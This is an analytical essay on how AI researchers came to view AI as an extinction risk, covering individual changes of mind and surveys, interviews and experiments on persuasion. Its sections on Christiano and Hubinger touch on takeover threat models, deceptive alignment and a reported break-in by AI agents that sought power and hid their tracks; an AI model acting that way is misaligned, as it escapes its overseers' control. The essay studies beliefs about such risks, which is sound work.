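Government texts that mention extinction tend to attribute the concern to experts. The most famous of these experts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI could end humanity, while LeCun continued to reject the idea. In cases like these, the scientists explain in their own words what moved them, which surveys and word counts don't capture.

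Showing that a scientist changed their mind requires a dated statement dismissing or ignoring the risk, a later one treating it as serious, and the scientist's own account of the reason. Without the earlier statement, a scientist who changed their mind looks the same as one who already held the view but had not said so publicly. It also matters whether the scientist had already heard the argument, which system or event they name, and whether the argument they now give is an old one.

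| Person | Earlier position | Later position | Conversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Aware of the danger, but thought brains superior to computer models | Calls AI an existential threat (2023) | Partly: he changed his mind about AI's abilities |
| Yoshua Bengio | Knew the arguments without taking them seriously | Warns of extinction (2023) | Yes, though mostly on his own recollection |
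| Douglas Hofstadter | Criticised GPT-3 as clueless | Expects AI to eclipse people (2023) | Yes on AI's abilities, less clearly on extinction |
| Stuart Russell | Publicly concerned by 2015 | Still concerned | No |
| Paul Christiano | 22% chance of AI takeover (2023) | High risk within three years (2026) | No: same argument, much earlier date |
| Evan Hubinger | Worked on deceptive alignment by 2019 | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade (2026) | No |
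| Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Melanie Mitchell | Rejected the argument | Rejected it after ChatGPT too | No |

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, and told a conference two days after the news broke that he was sounding the alarm. The date he left is a poor guide to when he changed his mind, because he had other reasons for leaving. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives age as one of them. Hinton also told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves, and that his praise of Google would be more credible from outside. Press accounts at the time placed his change of mind in 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems with much more data, so it may have begun before ChatGPT came out.

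Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the computer models that imitated them. Large language models made him doubt it. He was impressed that one could explain why a joke was funny, and he thought GPT-4 was starting to reason with common sense. These models have far fewer connections than a human brain, but he estimated that they hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person.

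His explanation is that digital systems can share what they learn. Suppose that *K* copies of a model start with the same weights *w*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each copy studies different material and works out a change to the weights, $\Delta_k$. Every copy can then apply the average change:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

All the copies have now learned something from all the material. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections, so someone who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly, in words.

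This is a good reason to expect digital systems to know more than any one person, and it rests on how developers already train large models. It applies less well to models in use, since what a chatbot learns in one conversation does not automatically reach its other copies. Bostrom had already listed easy copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although Hinton came to the idea through his own technical work.

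The sharing argument also doesn't cover what the system would want, so Hinton uses the older argument for that. He told the conference that an AI able to set its own subgoals would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", which is instrumental convergence in everyday language. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, had described the same idea eight years earlier. Hinton thus took the danger from existing arguments and added a reason to think it was close. He was not certain of the outcome. U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* quotes his hope that people might keep smarter machines benevolent, followed by "But maybe not."

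Hinton's earlier statements weaken the case that he was a convert. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) lists him with Russell and eight others as respectable supporters of the concern about AI. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* adds that when people asked him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to quote Robert Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". Since he had a stock answer to that question, he had already considered the danger. He appears to have changed his mind more about how capable AI was and how soon it might surpass people than about whether such a machine could be a threat.

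### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gives the clearest account of having known the argument and set it aside. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he had read several books on AI safety and spoken to people about it, but had not taken it seriously. ChatGPT made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He then thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He says emotion, particularly love, changed his mind.

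ChatGPT was therefore only part of the cause. It changed his estimate of the time available, and thinking of his family made him act on an argument he had known for years. Neither gave him new evidence that a powerful AI would have the wrong goals.

Bengio's earlier position is harder to document than his later one. Someone who once asked him about the danger of AI recalls that he jokingly wondered if he was speaking to a journalist, then replied that current AI was very far from raising such concerns. The recollection is undated and second-hand, but it fits Bengio's own account.

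News reports differed on Bengio's position in May 2023. AI Business wrote that neither Bengio nor LeCun quite agreed with Hinton. Fortune (2023), carrying an Associated Press story, quoted Bengio as saying that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. He may have agreed about the danger and disagreed about some detail, or his view may still have been changing that week. Lovely, who later interviewed him, also dates his warnings about extinction to 2023 and compares him to the Manhattan Project physicists who went on to oppose the hydrogen bomb.

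Most of the argument Bengio now gives is the older one, but he puts more weight on uncertainty. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic, he treats the risk as a product of probabilities that nobody knows exactly. He proposes averaging the product over the values that different experts would give:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\,]$$

Multiplying each expert's probabilities before averaging them can give a different result from averaging first. Suppose that the argument has two steps, that half the experts give each step a 90% chance, and that the other half give each step 10%. Averaging first gives 50% for each step and 25% for the whole argument. Multiplying first gives 81% for the worried experts and 1% for the others, which averages to 41%. Disagreement among experts can therefore make the risk larger than the typical answer to each step suggests.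 The result also depends heavily on who answers, and Bengio wants people with backgrounds in several fields, not only AI.

Bengio returned to the objections a year later in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he mentions numerous debates since then, many of them with his friend LeCun. He mainly adds a proposed remedy, a "Scientist AI" that would not be an agent and could help people build safer agents.

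### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and machines that drew many people into AI. He had long thought the human mind too intricate for machines to match any time soon. He spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, but did not adopt its outlook, and in 2022 he was still publishing examples of GPT-3's absurd answers. His case therefore includes a dated statement of his earlier view, which Hinton's and Bengio's cases lack.

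In a 2023 interview, Douglas Hofstadter said that progress in AI had caught him off guard and that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He named ChatGPT and similar systems as the reason, and compared the feeling to watching a tsunami approach.

His conclusion about extinction was much less definite. He said that AI might conceivably destroy humanity, or might just make it insignificant. He mainly feared that something more intelligent would eclipse human beings, a worry that overlaps with loss of control but is different from it. He did not base either possibility on instrumental convergence or any other account of how AI acquires harmful goals.

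His fear was not entirely new. In 2014 he told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified of AI research. He worried then that shallow computation might reproduce music and thought that he considered profoundly human. By 2023 he believed something like this was happening.

### Stuart Russell and the earlier converts

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, was one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in the field by 2015, according to the New Yorker. He liked to tell researchers about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story illustrates that a breakthrough can come suddenly, so the fact that a danger seems distant is not a reason to wait.

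His case shows that an expert could take the argument seriously without seeing ChatGPT. However, he had seen other demonstrations, so his case does not isolate the argument's effect. Deep learning had recently transformed speech and image recognition, and he told the New Yorker that nearly all his contemporaries could name progress they had not expected.

### Those who saw the same systems and did not move

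LeCun has as much technical authority as Hinton and Bengio. In 2019 he argued that evolution gave people a drive to dominate others, and that an AI would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Supporters of the AI-risk argument reply that an AI could seek power without that drive, because power is useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The main disagreement is therefore about whether developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. LeCun thinks they can. He also thinks current language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence would need.

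In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the danger was far off, and rapid progress ought to weaken that argument. After the extinction statement, he held to the same conclusion but relied more on AI's benefits, arguing that it should advance faster because people would need it against pandemics, climate change and asteroids. He almost certainly knew the opposing case, because his education company, DeepLearning.AI, reported on Hinton's resignation in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

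Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studied under Hofstadter, was present when he told the Google engineers he was terrified. She has argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to understand what people meant by their instructions. The usual reply is that a machine could understand an instruction without wanting to follow it. In June 2023 she and LeCun publicly debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI was an existential threat. She and Hofstadter shared much of their scientific background and saw the same systems, but only he came to expect that AI would soon surpass people.

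In October, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many of the new AI proofs were correct, but he still thought predictions that AI would soon kill everyone were irresponsible. In his view, AI could improve parts of its own machinery, but no one had shown that it could sustain the process without people. He compared this to research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. He also doubted that a system trained to meet fixed objectives could invent something like calculus or quantum mechanics.

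His objection to the intelligence explosion has some force. It is weaker against AI-risk arguments in general, because an AI would not need to invent a new branch of physics to break into computers or manipulate people. It also has little bearing on an explosion that people assist.

Critics like these have mostly made their case in interviews, posts and newspaper articles, and few scholarly papers set it out at length. That makes it harder to check whether their reasons have changed.

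### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026, Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. The 10% may not be an independent estimate, because Hubinger had published almost the same figure that week. Hinton had been calling AI an existential threat since 2023, so this was not a new change of mind, but he had later moved towards action by signing a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Bengio as a signatory too.

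Christiano looks more like a convert. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI on people's ratings that made ChatGPT possible. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in gradual, safe progress who now sees a risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In three public lectures in November, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

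But his 50-50 estimate in 2026 is close to the one he gave in 2023 for similar conditions. Fortune (2023) quoted him that spring as saying the chance of doom might be 50-50 shortly after AI reached human level. He also put the overall chance of a takeover at 22%, rising to about 50% if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it.

What changed was the date. Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview from 2023, gives his forecast for very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If the 22% applied whenever such AI arrived, his implied chance of a takeover by 2030 was roughly

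$$0.15 \times 0.22 \approx 0.03$$

or 3%. In September 2026, on joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His near-term estimate had thus risen about fivefold, with little sign of a change in how dangerous he thought powerful AI would be. The calculation is rough, since the definitions differ and he warned that his 2023 numbers varied from day to day.

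He attributed his change of view to recent incidents. He had long thought that training AI to maximise reward might lead it to seek power and hide its tracks, and he said the incidents showed this was more than theoretical. In his lectures, he argued that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim for full control. His account is unusually direct evidence that incidents, as well as demonstrations of ability, affected an expert's estimate. Zvi (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

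As far as the record shows, the Anthropic staff who spoke out in September had not changed their minds either. Hubinger helped introduce the term "deceptive alignment" in 2019, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that influential figures had echoed his position for years. He said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Jacob Coxon's resignation post doesn't describe a change of mind. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

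Coxon's post had over 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios, but Fortune (2026) counts it as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. Many people heard the argument for the first time, while the fourth level of uptake had barely changed among the people behind these departures and statements.

### How far to trust these accounts

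People who explain a change of mind afterwards may remember it as simpler than it was. Bengio described his in a talk a couple of years later. He may well be right that ChatGPT prompted it, but he cannot know what he would have thought by then without ChatGPT. Hinton's account is more useful on this point because he gave it within about a year of changing his mind.

The accounts are also not independent. Hinton and Bengio had worked in the same small field for decades, and Bengio endorsed Hinton's concerns within days of Hinton's resignation. A famous scientist's warning gives colleagues a reason to reconsider, so the two changes of mind that spring may partly share a cause.

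Employment affects what people say in public, as Hinton acknowledged. Coxon's claim about private fear suggests that some apparent converts might have been worried already and only later become free to say so. Employment can also give people a reason to express alarm. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's warning as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing, though Coxon had denied that the fears were a stunt.

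Selection is a bigger problem, because the press may be more likely to report on researchers who change their minds. If 100 out of 1,000 researchers change their minds, and the press reports on 20% of them and 1% of the other 900, readers hear about 20 converts and 9 people who kept their views. Most researchers then seem to have converted, although only a tenth did. ESPAI's median for an extremely bad outcome did not change in 2023, the year Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter spoke out, so their changes of mind were probably not typical of the field.

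A few cases can still rule out simple explanations. Bengio had known the argument for years before it persuaded him, so hearing it was not enough to change his mind. Seeing a powerful model is not always enough either, since LeCun, Ng and Mitchell all saw ChatGPT and remained unpersuaded.

Better evidence would come from people who say in advance what would change their minds. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni came close in 2015, when he told the New Yorker that the disagreement was largely about time scales and asked for evidence of faster progress. Even then, people can reinterpret the result. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research to describe the content of images. A month later, Google announced a system that could caption images, and Poggio replied that it did not understand what it saw.

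## What happens when researchers hear the arguments

Yoshua Bengio had read several books on AI safety before he took their warnings seriously. If most researchers are like him, spreading the arguments more widely would change few minds. Several small studies since 2022 have measured how many researchers know the arguments, or recorded how people reacted when presented with them. Only one randomly assigned people to read different texts.

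### How many researchers know the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some sense, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, about 10% of those invited, tested this knowledge in more detail. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence. The 21% in the paper's abstract is the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

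Together, the two studies suggest that knowledge of alignment spread between 2022 and 2025. In Field's survey, 70% of academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem, which is a stricter test than having heard of it. But part of the difference could come from who replied, because Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety, while people interested in the subject may have been more likely to complete Field's survey.

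People can also hold an idea without knowing its technical name. Most of Field's respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Machine learning is a broad field, and 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard statistical model. The survey is therefore better evidence of who has read the literature on AI risk than of who has considered its ideas.

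### Familiarity and concern

Field identified two clusters of opinion, AI as a tool and AI as an agent, by asking respondents how far they agreed with nine statements. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. In the agent cluster, people who expected AI to develop self-preservation drives tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

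These are clusters of statements, and respondents do not divide neatly into two camps. The average answer on whether future AI will be a tool without goals was almost exactly neutral. Because 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Respondents who knew the literature were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weaker link, with a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

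A few safety specialists could explain much of the link. They made up 9% of the sample, or about eight people, and most came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off. About 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or four people, agreed with that idea. If the 26 included all eight specialists and none of the specialists agreed, then four of the other 18 did, or 22%. The difference between 22% and 41% is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

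*The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field for the claim that experts disagree about the probability of doom partly because their exposure to the main safety arguments differs. That may be true, but Field's survey shows only that knowledge and worry are correlated. As with ESPAI, respondents may have been worried before they learned the arguments.

### Laboratories and universities

Where researchers work also affects how often they hear the arguments and what they risk by repeating them. Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

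Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons went beyond a takeover by machines. Eighteen interviewees said it would amplify all the other risks, 17 worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind, and six feared that whoever automated research first would gain too much power.

The figure of 20 out of 25 does not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues recruited partly by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion" and partly through their own contacts, and 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviewer also discussed automated research at length before asking participants how worrying they found it.

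Every respondent at a leading company said that discussions of AI improving itself were regular and encouraged. Academics, by contrast, described a culture in which scepticism is a sign of competence. One doctoral student said that a person who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at a company thought academics might fear for their funding.

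Company researchers attributed the difference to having watched colleagues' objections fail as systems improved, which made them less inclined to trust the next objection. But they noted that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies, so some were probably convinced before they arrived. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. The interviews included nine academics and seven current company staff, too few to show how much each explanation contributes.

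The interviewer also asked the researchers what evidence would change their minds. Most answers were about things AI might do, such as working alone on a 40-hour project or writing 10,000 lines of correct code. These researchers apparently expected demonstrations to persuade them more than further argument would.

### Gates's conversations

Gates's interviews also tested the arguments on people hearing them for the first time. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the Zoom conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates paid the participants. Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was instrumental convergence, which Gates illustrated with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and leaves inconvenient facts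 out of its memo.

Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point, and 40 responded without ever doing so. For instrumental convergence, the numbers were 55 and 36. This way of counting is generous because it treats anyone who once called an argument valid as accepting it. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation.

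Thirty people who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the alignment argument. They made up about 53% of the newcomers, compared with roughly 64% acceptance among people who had heard of it. The 11-point difference is about the size of its standard error. About half of the newcomers found the argument sound the first time someone explained it to them, which counts against the idea that experts reject it unless they already belong to the community where it arose.

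Gates contacted 86 of the participants again at the end of July 2022, about five months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so it cannot have affected their answers.

A lasting effect does not necessarily mean greater concern, since the follow-up included no question about which beliefs had changed or in which direction. People who had accepted the alignment argument during the interview were, if anything, less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the others (about 60%). The sceptics may have had more to reconsider, or may just have found the discussion interesting.

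Researchers' actions changed even less than their beliefs. During the interviews, 13 researchers expressed some interest in working on long-term safety but had reservations, and none of them later reported doing anything new. Most had said they needed to learn more, or needed a specific research question or better incentives.

The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have reported a lasting change after an hour's conversation about something else. Gates also said that the response rate was very low and that the people who agreed to talk were probably friendlier than most. The interviewer tended to skip questions that would frustrate a sceptical participant, including whether the conversation had changed their mind. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, but the share among all 97 would probably be lower.

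### What researchers like to read

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to rate several texts and a talk presenting the arguments (*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*). Participants scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. Gates's talk and a piece by Sam Bowman came next, followed by texts by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The least popular texts were by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, whose work tends to be popular with people already worried about AI risk. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for authors from their own field. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis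 on fear or extinction.

The ratings measured approval, and a text can win approval by leaving out the claim that readers would dispute. High ratings therefore don't show that the argument just needs to be presented better. A commenter on the post pointed out that Steinhardt's series makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment. In a discussion of the same study on another forum, readers worried that materials that appeal to researchers may not communicate the most pressing problems directly.

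Reputation might explain some of the ranking too. One commenter suggested showing the same texts under different authors' names, which would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the person making it. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be money or access to researchers for such a test.

The study also left out the paper by Ngo and colleagues, although they wrote it for this audience. Gates wanted to test it but thought the revised version might have come out too late to include.

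### The one randomised test

Field's survey included the experiment that Gates and Burns did not run. Participants rated the nine statements, read a short, randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. The passage came from an essay by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, for the control group, an ordinary magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

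Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible of the three warnings, but Field found no statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the control group's answers changed in much the same way, so answering the same questions twice could account for the shift.

With only 87 people left by this stage, or about 22 per passage, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then

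$$1.2\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{22}}\approx 0.36$$

Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would reduce this, perhaps by half. Even so, the experiment would probably have missed a shift of less than half a point, and half a point is a large change to expect from less than five minutes of reading.

The passages were not a strong test either. Joy's essay is mainly about technologies other than AI. Several readers objected to passages that extended a trend line into the future, and one wrote that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows not to do that. Only Russell's passage was mainly about alignment, so at most about twenty people read the core of the argument.

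### Forecasters who argued for months

The longest exposure to the arguments came in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and other threats in four stages. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason both to listen and to persuade.

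The experts gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and the two groups' estimates hardly converged. The plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction into good shared forecasts. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that AI produced the largest disagreement of any risk, even after participants exchanged millions of words. They call the failure to converge the study's most puzzling scientific question.

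Forecasting in the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The tournament therefore shows that argument alone changed informed people's views very little. However, many of the experts specialised in other risks, and the superforecasters were not AI researchers.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, shortly after GPT-4 appeared, with 22 people who already disagreed about AI, 11 of them concerned and 11 sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the format as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

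Both groups ended close to where they had started. As Matthews (2024) explains in Vox, the event they were forecasting was extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy less than 1% of its present size. Someone can expect AI to do enormous damage and still consider that outcome very unlikely, so the gap between the groups does not mean that the sceptics thought AI was safe.

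*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the project, presents it as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration. These limits are not unique to AI. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those collaborations at least produced new experimental data, but nobody can run an experiment to see whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

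### The disagreements that remain

Gates's interviews give the most detail about where in the argument researchers stop agreeing. Those who rejected the alignment argument often thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch faults before release. Some pointed out that people don't share one another's goals either, and that society copes. Others thought imperfect alignment would be enough.

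The objections to instrumental convergence were similar. Researchers mostly said that nobody would design an objective that gave a system such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Ngo and colleagues' argument about deceptive alignment directly addresses the point about testing, but a sceptic can still doubt that deceptive systems will ever exist or expect developers to find better tests.

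These disagreements are about how engineers and institutions will behave over decades, which researchers can disagree on even when they understand every step of the argument. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees considered misuse of AI a bigger problem than misaligned AI, and 11 thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

By 2025, the researchers Field interviewed also disagreed about the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and having good research ideas, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. If AI can run experiments but cannot tell a promising idea from a poor one, research still needs people, and the runaway improvement in the AI-risk argument is less likely.

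### The Harvard event

One study found a clear shift after a single evening. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

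*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Respondents answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general extinction question by choosing one of seven probability ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which overstates the change.

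| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The participants who reported the least prior familiarity changed their views most, which fits Gates's finding that the argument can persuade newcomers. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose opinion had just changed might well have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would by itself produce some of the pattern. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support a conclusion.

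The result is weak evidence about AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in ESPAI's 2023 survey. The Harvard question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. The audience was unusual even for Harvard. Before the event, 93% of them agreed with the extinction statement, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

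The study also can't show whether the change lasted, because nobody surveyed the audience again later. It had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the study, though he and Kestin discuss most of these limitations themselves.

Suppose the effect did carry over to researchers. One way to translate it is through odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. New evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that reflects its strength, known as the likelihood ratio:

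$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

The rise from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same factor would move a researcher from 5% to about 6.4%. This is only an illustration, because averages hide a lot of individual variation, but a talk that visibly moves an audience near 50% could shift sceptical researchers by too little for a small survey to detect.

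### Do arguments move experts?

The simplest interpretation of these studies is that arguments alone change few experts' minds. Forecasters argued for months without converging, and the randomly assigned readings had no detectable effect. The cases of Bengio and LeCun are consistent with this.

The forecasting studies are a poor guide to how researchers react when they first hear the argument. The 2023 collaboration deliberately recruited people who disagreed, and by then many had presumably heard the main points on both sides. Hearing an argument again is not new evidence for someone who has already taken it into account, so it should barely change their view. The participants may therefore have been reasonable to keep their views. But their familiarity with the arguments does not explain why each side gave so little weight to the disagreement of intelligent, well-informed people on the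 other side.

The explanation that the studies used the wrong texts has less support. Gates and Burns showed that researchers prefer technical writing by their peers, but not that such writing changes their estimates. In Field's experiment, Russell's passage was the best received but had no detectable effect on belief. The best evidence for this explanation comes from research on conspiracy beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* recounts earlier experiments which found that talking with a chatbot could durably reduce belief in a conspiracy theory when the chatbot answered each person's own reasons. A fixed passage cannot respond to individual readers, but an interviewer like Gates can at least respond to what the researcher has just said.

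The comparison has limits, because a chatbot can often refute a conspiracy theory with established facts, but no comparable facts settle what future AI will want. Still, the format of the exchange may matter as much as the text.

The arguments probably change the views of some researchers who have not encountered them before, but rarely of those who have. The evidence about newcomers is weaker because it relies on self-reports from Gates's participants and on an unusual audience at Harvard. If this pattern holds, translation efforts should have had most of their effect while the arguments were still unfamiliar, and further books and talks would change fewer researchers' minds unless they included new evidence.

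### What a proper trial would look like

A better test would recruit researchers from the conferences that ESPAI covers, with an invitation that does not mention AI risk. Participants would first answer the ESPAI extinction question, placed among unrelated questions so that its purpose was not obvious, and then report how much they already knew about the arguments.

The organisers would then randomly divide the participants into four groups. One would read a technical version of the argument, such as Ngo and colleagues' paper, and another would see a demonstration of what current AI can do. A third would get both, and the fourth would read an unrelated machine learning text of similar length. Comparing the groups would show the separate effects of argument and demonstration, and whether each makes the other more persuasive. Randomly varying the author's name on the text would test the influence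 of reputation.

The participants would answer the same questions immediately afterwards and again six months later, ideally in a survey that seemed unrelated to the reading. The organisers should also record what participants do, such as whether they accept an offer of further reading or start a safety project, because Gates found that expressed interest did not lead to action. They would need to publish their analysis plan in advance, and people who believe the argument should not run the trial without sceptics.

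The required sample is large but not impossible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$ at the usual 5% level of significance, each side of the comparison needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

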